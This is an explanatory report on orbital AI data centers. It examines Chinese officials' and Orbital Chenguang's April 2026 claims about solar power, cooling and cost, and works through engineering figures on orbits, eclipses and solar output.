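# Claimed advantages of orbital AI data centers in China's April 2026 space computing push

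## What is an orbital AI data center?

An orbital data center is a set of solar-powered servers, on one or more satellites, that does computing work normally done on the ground. Chinese officials and engineers mostly use a broader term, "space computing power" (太空算力). Li Jie of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, described it to Xinhua reporter Zhou (2026) as infrastructure in space that combines computing, data storage and fast data links. People use the term for both a single AI chip on a camera satellite and a complex that draws as much power as a city.

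Nobody has built anything in orbit near the size of a large data center on the ground. In November 2025 Starcloud, an American startup, launched a satellite with five graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work). The satellite runs on about one kilowatt, as much as a toaster. The company's head, Philip Johnston, conceded in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space* that "calling it a data center is a stretch". Planned projects are far larger. In April 2026 the Beijing startup Orbital Chenguang announced 57.7 billion yuan ($8.4 billion) in credit lines for data centers in orbit. Banks had agreed, or stated an intention, to lend up to that sum.

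### One request, up and back down

Suppose someone asks a chatbot a question and a satellite computes the answer. The question travels over ordinary phone and cable networks to a ground station, which sends it up by radio or laser. It may then pass from one satellite to another. FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a notice from the US communications regulator, describes a system proposed by the rocket company SpaceX. Its computing satellites would pass traffic by laser to SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, which would exchange it with stations on the ground.

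An orbital data center's chips get their electricity from solar panels. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) assumes that panels turn this into about 400 watts of electricity per square meter. At that rate, a 100-kilowatt satellite would need about 250 square meters of panels, nearly the area of a tennis court.

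Almost all of that electricity leaves the satellite as heat. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, an engineering study from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, treats the heat that must be removed as practically equal to the electrical power, so a satellite that draws 100 kilowatts must shed about 100 kilowatts of heat for as long as it runs. On the ground, air and water carry heat away. A satellite has no surrounding air or water, so pipes take the heat from the chips to a radiator, a panel that emits it into space as infrared radiation. If the radiator is too small, the chips have to slow down or they overheat.

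Particles from the Sun and deep space strike the electronics. The radiation energy a chip absorbs over its life (its total ionizing dose) gradually damages it, while a single energetic particle can immediately flip a stored bit or crash a processor (a single-event effect). If neither corrupts the answer, a few kilobytes of text return by the same route as the question.

### The dawn-dusk orbit

Most plans put the satellites in low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 kilometers above the surface. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), Google's study for its Suncatcher project, proposes 650 kilometers. A satellite at that height circles the planet in about 98 minutes. On an ordinary orbit, it spends part of each lap in eclipse, when Earth blocks its sunlight. Turyshev's geometry gives a worst case of about 35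 minutes per lap. Batteries have to run the chips during the eclipse, so the satellite must carry them and extra solar panels to recharge them.

A dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of Earth's shadow. It passes near both poles and follows the line between day and night, so the satellite crosses the equator at about 6 am and 6 pm local time (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). Seen from the Sun, the orbit looks like a ring around the edge of the Earth, so the satellite rarely passes behind the planet.

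The orbit can keep facing the Sun all year because Earth bulges at the equator. The extra mass there pulls unevenly on the satellite and slowly turns the plane of its orbit. Without this turning, the plane would keep a fixed direction among the stars while Earth travels around the Sun, so a plane that faced the Sun in March would be edge-on to it by June, with an eclipse on every lap. At the right combination of height and tilt, the plane turns once a year, a little less than one degree a day, which keeps it in step with the Sun. Engineers call such an orbit sun-synchronous. The match is not perfect because Earth's axis is tilted, and at these heights a season of short eclipses remains each year.

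Some plans also use other orbits. SpaceX asked the FCC for both sun-synchronous orbits and orbits tilted only 30 degrees from the equator, where satellites regularly pass through Earth's shadow.

### Watts, TOPS and kilograms

Engineers rate data centers by electrical power. A small LED night-light uses about a watt, and a toaster uses about a kilowatt (1,000 watts). A megawatt (1,000 kilowatts) covers the average use of roughly 800 American homes. A gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) is the output of a large nuclear reactor.

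A current AI rack, one cabinet of servers, uses 120 kilowatts according to Van Berkel, so a one-gigawatt data center holds about 8,000 racks. Turyshev calculates that the same gigawatt in orbit would take 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each, not counting spares. SpaceX's first design for an orbital data center satellite, AI1, has a power of 150 kilowatts according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026), and a wingspan of 70 meters according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). A gigawatt would take nearly 6,700 AI1 satellites, even if all their power went to the chips.

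Computing speed can be measured in TOPS, or trillions of arithmetic operations per second, but a TOPS figure means little without the number format. AI chips can store a number in 4, 8, 16 or 32 binary digits (bits). Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. As a rule of thumb, halving the length about doubles the operations per second on a chip that supports both formats, so one chip can have several correct ratings. Chen, Song and Zhang (2026), in *抢占太空算力战略制高点*, an article from the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, report up to 744 TOPS for a single Chinese satellite, without stating the format alongside the figure. Van Berkel's 120-kilowatt rack reaches about 500,000 TOPS in formats of 8 to 16 bits, some 670 times as much, though the missing format could easily shift the ratio by a factor of two.

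The demands on an orbital data center depend partly on whether it trains AI models or runs them. Training builds a model from data. For the largest models, it takes months and hundreds of thousands of processors, which keep exchanging partial results. Van Berkel cites measurements of an older model, GPT-3, in which this communication took 20 to 50 percent of training time, depending on the generation of chip. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, like the chatbot question above. One well-equipped satellite may hold all the chips needed to answer a request, but training a leading model would be spread over thousands of satellites and depend on the links between them.

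Launch companies charge by weight, so a design's launch cost depends on two more figures: mass per kilowatt, the kilograms of satellite needed for each kilowatt of electrical power, and launch price, the price per kilogram to orbit. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a value Turyshev uses, and a round $1,000 per kilogram, launch alone would cost $40,000 per kilowatt. The energy efficiency of ground facilities is usually measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1.3 means that cooling and other overheads add 30 percent to the computers' electricity use. Orbit reaches cost parity when a unit of computing costs the same there as on the ground.

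### Space data and ground data

A satellite that answers a chatbot question sent from Earth is processing ground data in orbit (地数天算, *dishu tiansuan*). A satellite that analyzes its own photographs of a coastline is processing space data in orbit (天数天算, *tianshu tiansuan*). The established practice is for satellites to send their raw data down to be processed by computers on the ground.

The case for changing that practice is that satellites have limited time and bandwidth for sending data to the ground. A satellite company's vice president says in Yang's China Securities Journal report, *从“天数地算”到“天数天算” 算力新基建启航太空新时代* (2025), that a satellite in low orbit has four to eight contacts a day, each lasting 5 to 10 minutes, which gives it at most 80 minutes. An estimate in EHangzhou's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026) puts one remote-sensing satellite's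 output at about 0.1 petabyte, or 100,000 gigabytes, a day. Sending all of it down in 80 minutes would take nearly 170 gigabits per second throughout, and Turyshev puts the peak rates of the best demonstrated laser downlinks at 100 to 200 gigabits per second. A satellite that finds the ships in its own pictures could send a list of their positions instead.

It is less clear how much data currently goes to waste. Chen and colleagues write that about 90 percent of raw satellite data loses its value because it cannot reach the ground in time. Yang (2026), in *人工智能与太空算力双向奔赴*, writes that 90 percent of remote-sensing data is not yet put to effective use. The vice president said in 2025 that more than 90 percent of images are not available as soon as a satellite takes them. These three claims differ, and their shared figure looks more like a rule of thumb than a measurement.

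An argument for orbital computing can hold for processing satellite images but not for running chatbots. An imaging satellite that processes its pictures on board does not have to wait for its next ground station, a wait that Chen and colleagues put at tens of minutes to hours after a missed pass. A chatbot user gets no such speedup, because sending the question to orbit adds a trip that would otherwise be unnecessary. Processing images in orbit also reduces the data sent to the ground, while serving users on the ground adds traffic in both directions.

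Cheap sunlight, by contrast, matters mainly for work done for users on the ground. It is the main reason to send that work to orbit, where solar power has to cost less than grid power even with the launch included. It hardly matters for the imaging satellite, which is going up anyway, and a one-kilowatt computer aboard it relieves the grid of only about one kilowatt.

Turyshev builds this difference into his model. Processing space data is worthwhile if it reduces traffic to the ground enough, or if it allows a decision before the next contact with the ground. Computing for ground users is worthwhile only if the system has little mass per kilowatt, exchanges little data with Earth for the energy it uses, and has chips that stay busy and keep working for years. He places computing on satellites that already relay internet traffic between these two cases, since the communications service covers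 part of the cost. He considers processing space data and computing on relay satellites credible early uses. In his model, general computing for ground users also requires very cheap launch and construction.

Chinese sources often don't distinguish between the two uses. Yang's 2026 article attributes the rise of space computing to shortages of energy and land on the ground and, in the same sentence, to unused satellite data. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) is more explicit about its purpose, presenting the company's system as a way to meet AI demand from consumers, businesses and "billions of users worldwide". Chen and colleagues make more modest claims. They see orbit as a complement to ground data centers, useful where networks do not reach or where a decision cannot wait, and they accept that ground data centers are cheaper in other cases.

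### Three designs

The smallest design is a computer on an observation satellite. Satellites have long done fixed tasks on board, such as converting file formats. Xinmin Evening News (2026) compares these older satellites to early mobile phones because nobody could upgrade their software. Newer ones, including China's Jilin-1 and Dongfang Huiyan satellites, carry AI chips that run small models and pick out objects in images. These satellites are launched for their cameras, and the computer adds a little to their mass and power use.

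A constellation of computing satellites uses lasers to link many spacecraft into one network. China's Three-Body constellation, a project of Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, is an example, but its purpose is to process space data. Google's and SpaceX's designs are also constellations of this kind, meant for general AI work.

Satellites need very fast links to work as one machine. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues want about 10 terabits (10,000 gigabits) per second between neighbors, while commercial laser links between satellites offer 1 to 100 gigabits per second. The light a satellite receives weakens with the square of the distance, so their example has 81 satellites flying inside a circle of one kilometer radius, some of them only 100 to 200 meters apart. The team has sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction on a laboratory bench.

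Robots or astronauts would assemble the largest design in orbit. *Why we should train AI in space*, Starcloud's white paper (Feilden, Oltean and Johnston, 2024), describes a five-gigawatt data center with a solar array about 4 kilometers on each side. With the cell efficiency and coverage the white paper assumes, an array that size would generate closer to 4.3 gigawatts, so it would have to be slightly larger. Containers full of servers would dock to a central spine, ideally through one port for power, data and cooling, and operators could swap out old containers. Chen and colleagues describe a Chinese plan for a gigawatt-scale data center in a dawn-dusk orbit at 700 to 800 kilometers. It also depends on assembly in orbit, which its engineers hope to master between 2028 and 2030.

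A single large structure needs no laser links between its parts. But NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a University of Virginia report, warns that damage to one subsystem can disable the whole platform, whereas a constellation keeps working when it loses a satellite. However, a constellation's closely spaced satellites risk colliding with each other. Google's team chose small satellites partly because a giant structure needs extra mass for stiffness and has more trouble avoiding debris. The European Union's ASCEND project combines the two approaches. By 2036, it would fly 13 blocks of 800 kilowatts each in formation, for a total of about 10 megawatts.

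### From white paper to FCC approval

Van Berkel credits Starcloud's September 2024 white paper with first setting out the idea, but the European Union had started its ASCEND project in 2023, and the white paper cites that project's results. Much bigger companies followed. Google announced Suncatcher in November 2025, with two test satellites due in 2027. On January 30, 2026, SpaceX applied to launch up to a million computing satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometers. In February, when SpaceX announced that it was buying the AI company xAI, Elon Musk, who runs both, predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. The FCC approved SpaceX's application on November 25, and Smith reports that SpaceX has until 2033 to launch the first satellite and until 2040 to launch the last. A week later, according to Jewett's *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform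 for Space, Working With SpaceX* (2026), the chipmaker Nvidia presented a version of its Vera Rubin AI platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX. Few of the planned satellites have been launched. At the end of July 2026, NewSpace Index's *Space Data Center Constellations* (2026) listed 12 launched satellites out of 2,800 planned for the Chinese program that includes Three-Body, and none of SpaceX's million. Starcloud, which had once drawn a single giant structure, had launched one of a planned 88,000 satellites.

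## What did Orbital Chenguang and Chinese officials claim in April 2026?

Chinese officials and state-linked experts claimed in April 2026 that computers in orbit would have cheap solar power, easy cooling and worldwide reach, and could turn satellite data into answers within seconds. Few gave figures. Orbital Chenguang's own news that month was about funding, and the engineering plan it hopes to fund dates from November 2025.

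### The April 3 conference

At the 2026 Space Computing Industry Conference in Beijing, Zhao Ce, a deputy director at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), named three advantages of space computing: real-time processing in orbit, low-cost energy and wide-area coverage. CGTN's *China steps up space computing industry development* (2026) dates the speech to Friday, April 3. *Nation to advance space computing industry amid global race for tech edge* (Ma, 2026) adds that Zhao was comparing orbit with data centers on the ground and also expected better resistance to jamming. Neither account gives a price for the energy.

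Zhao was more guarded than the short list suggests. Cui's (2026) longer report for Science and Technology Daily, *我国将加快太空算力产业生态培育*, quotes him naming chip performance, links between satellites, power supply and heat removal as challenges. So he counted power as both an advantage and an engineering problem. The uses he wanted companies to develop were also modest, and included processing remote-sensing images in real time, improving communications, and handling data for drones and emergency services. Most of these jobs involve satellites' own data or users whom ground networks serve badly.

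Yu Guobin, a commercial space official, went further at the same conference. According to Cui, he said that ground data centers use a lot of energy, compete for scarce land, cost a lot to cool and cover a limited area, so they can hardly meet future demand. He argued that moving to orbit can fundamentally remove the limits on energy and space. Xinhua's *China's space-based computing cloud starts regular in-orbit services* (2026), published in August, quotes him in English as calling it "a zero-carbon, sustainable, and widely accessible alternative". "Zero-carbon" can only describe the electricity a satellite uses in orbit, since building and launching the satellite produces emissions.

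"Fundamentally" is also a strong word for the amounts of power involved. According to figures Yang cites from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), China's data centers used 196 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and are forecast to use 500 to 700 billion in 2030. A one-gigawatt orbital data center running all year would use about 8.8 billion, less than 2 percent of the 2030 forecast, so it would take dozens of them to make a large difference.

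Reports disagree about where Yu works. Xinhua's August report and Cui place him at the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense, which oversees the defense industry. Yang places him at the China National Space Administration, as does Xinhua's *From ground to orbit* (2026). All four call him deputy director of the commercial space department. The two agencies have long shared a head, so both descriptions may be right.

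Yang reports that, besides making a case based on cost, Yu described space computing as a way to secure strategic resources in space and give China a stronger voice there. A government with those aims might build orbital data centers even if ground ones stayed cheaper. In April, though, China was still studying the question. Yu said the space agency had held a kickoff meeting and an expert meeting for a feasibility study of a computing constellation.

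### "Green" computing and the deep cold

The most direct claim about cooling came from Xie Lina, an expert at CAICT. According to Ma's April 10 article, Xie considers space computing naturally "green" because it runs on solar energy and needs no energy-intensive air or water cooling. She also said that satellites that process their own data could cut the time for disaster warnings and resource monitoring from several hours to seconds. The speedup applies to space data, while the cooling claim matters mostly for large-scale computing for users on the ground, where cooling is a big expense.

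Her colleague Li Jie made a much weaker claim about energy than Yu's, and one that is easier to defend. She told Zhou that space computing efficiently uses solar energy and the deep cold of space, and can "supplement" energy on the ground.

CAICT has both expertise and a stake in the industry. A body it initiated runs the Space Computing Power Professional Committee, an industry group launched at the April conference. Xinhua's April report also cites a preliminary CAICT estimate that China's space computing industry will exceed 250 billion yuan by 2030.

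The Communist Party newspaper People's Daily made a similar case on April 10. According to Chinascope's English summary, *China Advances “Space Computing” to Support Future AI and Data Needs* (2026), the newspaper acknowledged that launches and hardware make the initial cost high but predicted long-term savings from solar power, "natural cooling" and sending less data to the ground. It expected cost parity in about 15 years.

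Yan Zhiyong, a researcher at the state-owned cloud company China Telecom Cloud, gave the most detailed version on April 24, at a forum for China's Space Day. According to Xinhua, he said that:

- solar generation in space can be several times as efficient as on the ground, almost unaffected by night and weather;
- the deep cold of space, close to absolute zero, can greatly reduce the energy needed for cooling;
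- 70 percent of the world's land and 95 percent of its oceans have no network coverage;
- natural disasters can damage data centers on the ground.

Yan's solar claim must have referred to the energy a panel yields over a year, because a solar cell does not convert sunlight several times better just by being in orbit. His point about coverage is mainly an argument for satellite internet, which can connect a ship to a data center on the ground without any computing in orbit.

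Yan also said that data centers use 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, 40 percent of it for cooling, and that this leaves little room to improve their efficiency. That conclusion does not follow, because a data center that uses 40 percent of its electricity for cooling has a PUE of at least 1.67 and could save a great deal of electricity by cooling its servers better.

But Yan also said that vacuum, temperature swings, microgravity and radiation are severe problems for hardware, and that maintaining a satellite after launch is "prohibitively expensive or even impossible". He gave the clearest warning about repair of any speaker who praised orbit's power and cooling that month.

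Other speakers gave different reasons for putting computers in space. According to Xinhua, Li Chao of Zhejiang Lab told a Space Day forum that up to 90 percent of satellite data is lost before anyone can use it properly. Other Chinese sources use the 90 percent figure to make a weaker claim. Yang Liang, chief engineer at the Xi'an Microelectronics Technology Institute, told Zhou that space computing matters for data security and leadership in AI. Zhao Hongjie, an executive at the satellite company ADAspace, told Xinhua that space computing would become a public service like water and electricity.

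### 57.7 billion yuan in credit lines

Orbital Chenguang announced its first funding round and the credit lines on April 20. Some English reports call the company Orbital Twilight, a translation of its Chinese name (轨道辰光). China in Space's *China Seriously Backs Space-Based Compute With Over 57 Billion Yuan Financed* names eight investors that bought shares for an undisclosed sum, including Haisong Capital, Cathay Capital and Inno Angel Fund.

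The much larger figure, 57.7 billion yuan, comes from banks. China in Space lists twelve of them:

- Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China and Bank of Communications;
- Shanghai Pudong Development Bank, CITIC Bank, China Merchants Bank, China Minsheng Bank, Industrial Bank, Huaxia Bank and China Everbright Bank;
- Bank of Beijing and Bank of Hangzhou.

The company does not have this money. Shanghai Securities News (上海证券报) reports in *太空算力真火，创企3个月融资已3轮* that the company had signed strategic credit agreements with banks or received letters of intent from them. A letter of intent normally records that a bank is willing to consider a loan and leaves the amount and conditions to a later contract. A signed credit agreement goes further, but it usually only caps the total, and the bank still decides on each loan. Neither Shanghai Securities News nor China in Space says how much of the total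 each kind of document covers.

A later deal suggests how much might be available at first. *两大银行百亿元“陪跑”* (Hu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 two Chinese banks signed strategic credit agreements worth 10 billion yuan with the companies behind another planned computing constellation. The first installment was 1 billion yuan. One of the banks, Agricultural Bank of China, is also on Orbital Chenguang's list, though its terms for Orbital Chenguang may be different.

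Many headlines blurred the distinction. Semafor's *China bets on data centers in space* (2026) referred to "financing commitments", and China in Space's title described the whole sum as already "financed". *China backs orbital data center startup with $8.4 billion in credit lines* (Jones, 2026) was more precise.

Even if the banks lent the full $8.4 billion, it would pay to launch only about 210 megawatts, using the round figures of 40 kilograms per kilowatt and $1,000 per kilogram. That is roughly a fifth of one planned data center, and nothing would be left to build the satellites. The company would also have to repay the loans. Shanghai Securities News describes the company as still in the engineering validation stage, and in April it had not yet launched its first test satellite.

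The credit lines show that large Chinese banks, many of them state-owned, were willing to publicly associate themselves with the project. This is evidence of political and financial support, but little evidence that the bankers had checked the engineering.

### The plan from November 2025

Zhang Shancong, Orbital Chenguang's chairman and chief scientist, argued for putting data centers in orbit five months before the April announcement. At a meeting in Beijing on November 27, 2025, he said that data centers on the ground face "heavy land use, soaring energy consumption and limits on atmospheric cooling". *Institute to build space data centers* (Yang and Wang, 2025) reported the remark the next day.

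According to Yang and Wang, his institute also claimed that orbit allows continuous solar power and that surroundings at minus 270 degrees Celsius allow highly efficient passive cooling by radiation. Around the April announcement, China in Space reported Zhang's view that moving computing to space would relieve local power grids and reduce emissions that warm the atmosphere.

The plan places the data centers in a dawn-dusk orbit at 700 to 800 kilometers. It has three parts: computing satellites, relay satellites that carry data, and control stations on the ground. According to Shanghai Securities News, construction would run in three phases.

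From 2025 to 2027, engineers would work out power and cooling, build test satellites and launch a first constellation, totaling 200 kilowatts, to process space data. From 2028 to 2030, they would learn to assemble data centers in orbit, bring down costs and launch a second constellation to process ground data. From 2031 to 2035, factories would mass-produce satellites that dock in orbit to form several data centers, each with about one gigawatt of power and room for around a million AI chips.

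Under the plan's phases, by 2027 the project would at most be analyzing satellite data, with less power than two current AI racks use on the ground. Easing the pressure on China's land and electricity depends on processing data from the ground, which would start in 2028 at the earliest, and on gigawatt data centers, which are planned for the 2030s. Yang and Wang also give a target of 2028 to 2030 for computing in space to become comparable in price to computing on the ground, about a decade sooner than the forecast in People's Daily.

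The hardware was at a much earlier stage. Tang (2025) reports in *Beijing Institute to Build China's First Space Computing Center* that the first test satellite, Chenguang-1, has about as much computing power as one server on the ground. "Objectively speaking, its computing capacity is not large," Zhang said. The launch was due around the end of 2025 but slipped to July 24, 2026, according to DoNews's *北京发布太空数据中心在轨试验平台* (2026).

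### Conflicting figures for power, computing and spacecraft

Reports of the plan differ widely on its total power. Xinhua's *Beijing to build space data center 700-800 km above Earth* (2025) says the whole system will exceed one gigawatt. Yang and Wang give 16 gigawatts for 16 data centers, which matches the figure of about one gigawatt each in Shanghai Securities News. These figures are compatible if "exceeding a gigawatt" is a minimum and 16 gigawatts is the final goal. Xinhua's *Chinese tech firms race to build AI computing capabilities in space* (December 2025) gives a target above one gigawatt but then describes the finished project as "megawatt-scale", which is probably a translation error.

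The number of spacecraft is also unclear. China in Space writes of a "sixteen-spacecraft constellation", but the Chinese plan describes data centers made of many satellites that dock with each other, so sixteen is more likely the number of finished data centers. At 100 kilowatts per docked module, all sixteen would need 160,000 modules.

Shanghai Securities News gives the first phase's computing speed as 1,000 POPS, or a million TOPS. Tang gives 1,000 PFlops within three years. Both figures equal the same number of operations per second, but "Flops" refers to floating-point arithmetic, which handles decimal fractions, while "OPS" often refers to whole-number arithmetic. Neither report states how many bits each number has. At 200 kilowatts, a million TOPS would be 5,000 TOPS per kilowatt. That is about 20 percent better than the current ground rack in van Berkel's study, if the study's 8-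 to 16-bit formats are the right comparison. The target is demanding for hardware that also has to survive in space.

Tang also reports a target of 400,000 PFlops by 2030, which he says would equal the total capacity of China's ground data centers as of November 2025. Xinhua reported in December that the project would overtake those same data centers by 2035. Whichever date is right, the comparison looks doubtful. At the efficiency planned for the first phase, 400,000 PFlops would take about 80 megawatts. China's data centers drew an average of about 22 gigawatts in 2025, some 280 times as much. Ground centers should do less computing per watt because they also run storage, cooling and many ordinary servers, but a gap that large suggests that the two totals count different kinds of operations.

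### The institute, the city and CASC

Orbital Chenguang is closer to a city-backed research project than to an independent startup. It was founded in late 2024 as the first business to come out of the Beijing Astro-future Institute of Space Technology. Shanghai Securities News reports that the institute controls the company, and Zhang heads both.

The city's science commission organized the November 2025 meeting with the institute and promised more support. An official quoted by Tang called the data center a priority for making Beijing an international center of technology. Xinhua reports that at the same meeting, the institute and its affiliated companies began leading a consortium of 24 organizations. China in Space reports that Beijing's government and the computer maker Lenovo had earlier backed the institute with at least 140 million yuan. In late May 2026, Beijing's AI and commercial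 space funds invested in Orbital Chenguang directly, and another round soon followed.

China's main state space contractor, the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), separately announced plans in January 2026 for "gigawatt-level space digital infrastructure" during the 2026–2030 five-year plan, CGTN (2026) reported. Dawn, citing China's state broadcaster, reported that the system would process data from Earth in space. If CASC kept to that schedule, it would reach a gigawatt before Orbital Chenguang started building its large data centers.

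Little evidence suggests that the date is firm. *China seeks to actively advance into new commercial space spheres* (2026), an article on the website of Ukraine's space agency center, describes CASC's statement as a set of ambitions without confirmed budgets or timelines. China in Space says it is unclear whether CASC would build the data centers itself or coordinate private companies. News reports about "China's gigawatt plan" can easily conflate two projects with different owners and deadlines.

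### Doubts in the Chinese press

Chinese experts publicly raised serious objections that month. On April 15, Yang collected several of these objections in China Securities Journal, a state-run financial newspaper. Most came from people who work on space computing and want it to succeed.

Lu Jianhua, a Tsinghua University professor who directs a national laboratory for space networks, said engineers must first show they can solve the heat problem, rather than rush to launch satellites. He was equally worried about customers, and warned that expanding the industry without knowing who will pay would only cause more trouble later. He advised against copying Elon Musk's approach or piling up satellites, and wanted more work on fast links with the ground and on AI chips for space.

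Liu Yaoqi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, told Zhou that satellites have to use liquid cooling, which is more complicated than the air cooling common on the ground. He said everything from the pads on the chips to the reliability of the pumps needs extensive testing. This qualifies Xie's claim about cooling. An orbital data center may avoid the electricity that chillers and fans use on the ground, but it still needs liquid, pipes and pumps, and nobody will be nearby to fix a leak. But Liu also runs Comospace, a startup that builds space computers, and told Xinhua in 2025 that sunlight would power them almost for free.

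Song Zhengji of the Beijing Institute of Spacecraft System Engineering told Yang that building computing power in space costs about ten times as much as on the ground, and that parity might take another ten years or so. His institute belongs to CASC, which had announced a gigawatt of orbital infrastructure by 2030. His estimate is compatible with the claim of "low-cost energy", since sunlight is free once a satellite is in orbit, but the computing as a whole would still cost more than on the ground.

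Wang Shangguang, a dean at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, objected that satellites and ground systems use different protocols, so they do not yet form one network. He added that the satellites differ widely in capability and that their onboard computers are too weak. His university runs its own constellation of computing satellites, so he had practical experience of these problems.

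Two other April reports raised doubts about chips and rockets. Xinmin Evening News wrote that commercial chips make many errors under space radiation, while radiation-resistant ones are too slow for demanding AI work. Zhang Xiaodong, chief designer of the reusable Zhuque-3 rocket, told Zhou that China would need about 500 medium and large rockets a year to launch its planned satellites. He also said that China's reusable rockets were not yet ready for routine service.

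The April speakers rarely said whether they meant space data or ground data. When they did not, the table lists the claim under the use where it would matter most.

| Claim | Who made it | Which use it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time processing in orbit | Zhao Ce, MIIT, April 3 | Space data |
| Low-cost energy | Zhao Ce, April 3 | Mainly ground data |
| Wide or seamless global coverage | Zhao Ce and Yu Guobin, April 3 conference | Mainly ground data, for users without a network |
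| Escape from limits on energy, land and cooling; "zero-carbon" computing | Yu Guobin, commercial space official, April 3 conference | Ground data |
| Solar energy and deep cold can supplement energy on the ground | Li Jie, CAICT, early April | Ground data |
| No energy-intensive air or water cooling | Xie Lina, CAICT, published April 10 | Mainly ground data |
| Disaster warnings and monitoring in seconds, not hours | Xie Lina, published April 10 | Space data |
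| Lower long-term energy use through solar power and natural cooling | People's Daily, April 10 | Mainly ground data |
| Lower data transmission costs | People's Daily, April 10 | Space data |
| Lower emissions and less strain on power grids | Zhang Shancong, Orbital Chenguang, reported in April | Ground data |
| Solar generation several times better than on the ground | Yan Zhiyong, China Telecom Cloud, April 24 | Mainly ground data |
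| Deep cold greatly reduces cooling energy | Yan Zhiyong, April 24 | Mainly ground data |
| Up to 90 percent of space data is lost without processing | Li Chao, Zhejiang Lab, Space Day forum | Space data |

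## How much more solar power does orbit give?

A solar panel in a dawn-dusk orbit produces about three to five times as much electricity in a year as the same panel at a good site on the ground. So Yan Zhiyong's "several times" is accurate, and the light is almost constant, apart from a season of short eclipses. But the electricity is not yet cheap, because launching the panels costs far more than buying them.

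### A year's output per square meter

A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit at 750 kilometers is in sunlight about 97 percent of the time. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square meter, so each square meter facing the Sun receives nearly 11,600 kilowatt-hours a year. Cells that are 20 percent efficient would turn that into about 2,310 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

A solar plant's capacity factor is its average output as a share of its rated output. Manufacturers rate panels under light of 1,000 watts per square meter, but on the ground, night, clouds and low sun keep average output far below the rated output. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study from the AI strategy research group Forethought, uses capacity factors of 28 and 32 percent for two off-grid solar plants. These are modeling inputs rather than measurements from China, but they are a reasonable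 stand-in for a very good site in the deserts of western China. Panels that don't turn to follow the Sun may do worse, so the table also includes 20 percent.

| Ground capacity factor | Ground output per m² per year | Orbit's advantage with perfect panels | Orbit's advantage after losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 298 kWh | 7.8 times | 5.6 times |
| 20% | 350 kWh | 6.6 times | 4.8 times |
| 28% | 491 kWh | 4.7 times | 3.4 times |
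| 32% | 561 kWh | 4.1 times | 3.0 times |

The last column is the fairer comparison because it includes losses from heat and wiring, as ground capacity factors normally do. Forethought estimates that an array like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites loses 28 percent of its cells' output to heat, wiring and gaps between cells.

The advantage also depends on the orbit. In an ordinary orbit, eclipses of up to 35 minutes per revolution would cut these ratios by about a third.

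### Where "up to eight times" comes from

The best-known figure is higher, with Agüera y Arcas and colleagues writing that panels in certain orbits receive up to eight times as much solar energy a year as a panel "located on Earth at mid-latitude". They cite a US database of solar radiation but show no calculation. An eightfold advantage implies that the panel on Earth receives one eighth of 1,361 watts per square meter, or about 170, averaged over day and night and all seasons. That corresponds to a capacity factor of about 17 percent, which is more typical of an ordinary mid-latitude site than of a desert.

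The figure is plausible for the comparison Google's team made, but it is a poor guide to orbit's advantage over the places where a company would build a large solar plant.

Later accounts soon dropped the reference to mid-latitudes. In its announcement of the project, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Google Research described panels in orbit as "up to 8 times more productive than on earth". In September 2026, the Chinese business outlet Yicai repeated the figure in *让算力在太空跑起来？* as output per unit area. It credited the figure to academic research and did not specify the type of site on Earth used for comparison.

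### Eclipses at 750 kilometers

An altitude of 750 kilometers is the middle of Orbital Chenguang's planned range. Whether a satellite there passes through Earth's shadow depends on the angle between the Sun and the plane of its orbit, which engineers call β (beta). At 90 degrees the orbit faces the Sun squarely. As β falls, the far side of the orbit dips toward the shadow. Cooper and Nikas (2026), in *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame*, give the standard formula for a circular orbit:

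share of the orbit in shadow = (1/π) × arccos(√(1 − c²) / cos β), where c = R / (R + h)

R is Earth's radius, 6,378 kilometers, and h is the satellite's altitude. At 750 kilometers, c is 0.895. The whole orbit is in sunlight when β is at least arcsin(c), or 63.5 degrees.

β falls below that limit because the orbit and Earth's axis are both tilted. A sun-synchronous orbit at this height is tilted about 8.4 degrees from the poles, and the Sun moves 23.4 degrees north and south of the equator over the year. Near one solstice the two angles add up, so the orbit is almost 32 degrees away from facing the Sun and β drops to about 58.2 degrees. By the formula, 17.9 percent of the orbit is then in shadow. Each orbit takes 99.8 minutes, so the longest eclipse lasts just under 18 minutes.

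The eclipse season lasts about 77 days, a figure interpolated between Cooper and Nikas's results of 80 days at 725 kilometers and 74 days at 800. Eclipses last a few minutes or less at first, lengthen until the solstice and then shorten, adding up to roughly 265 hours a year. The season falls around December if the satellite crosses the equator northbound at 6 am, and around June if it does so at 6 pm.

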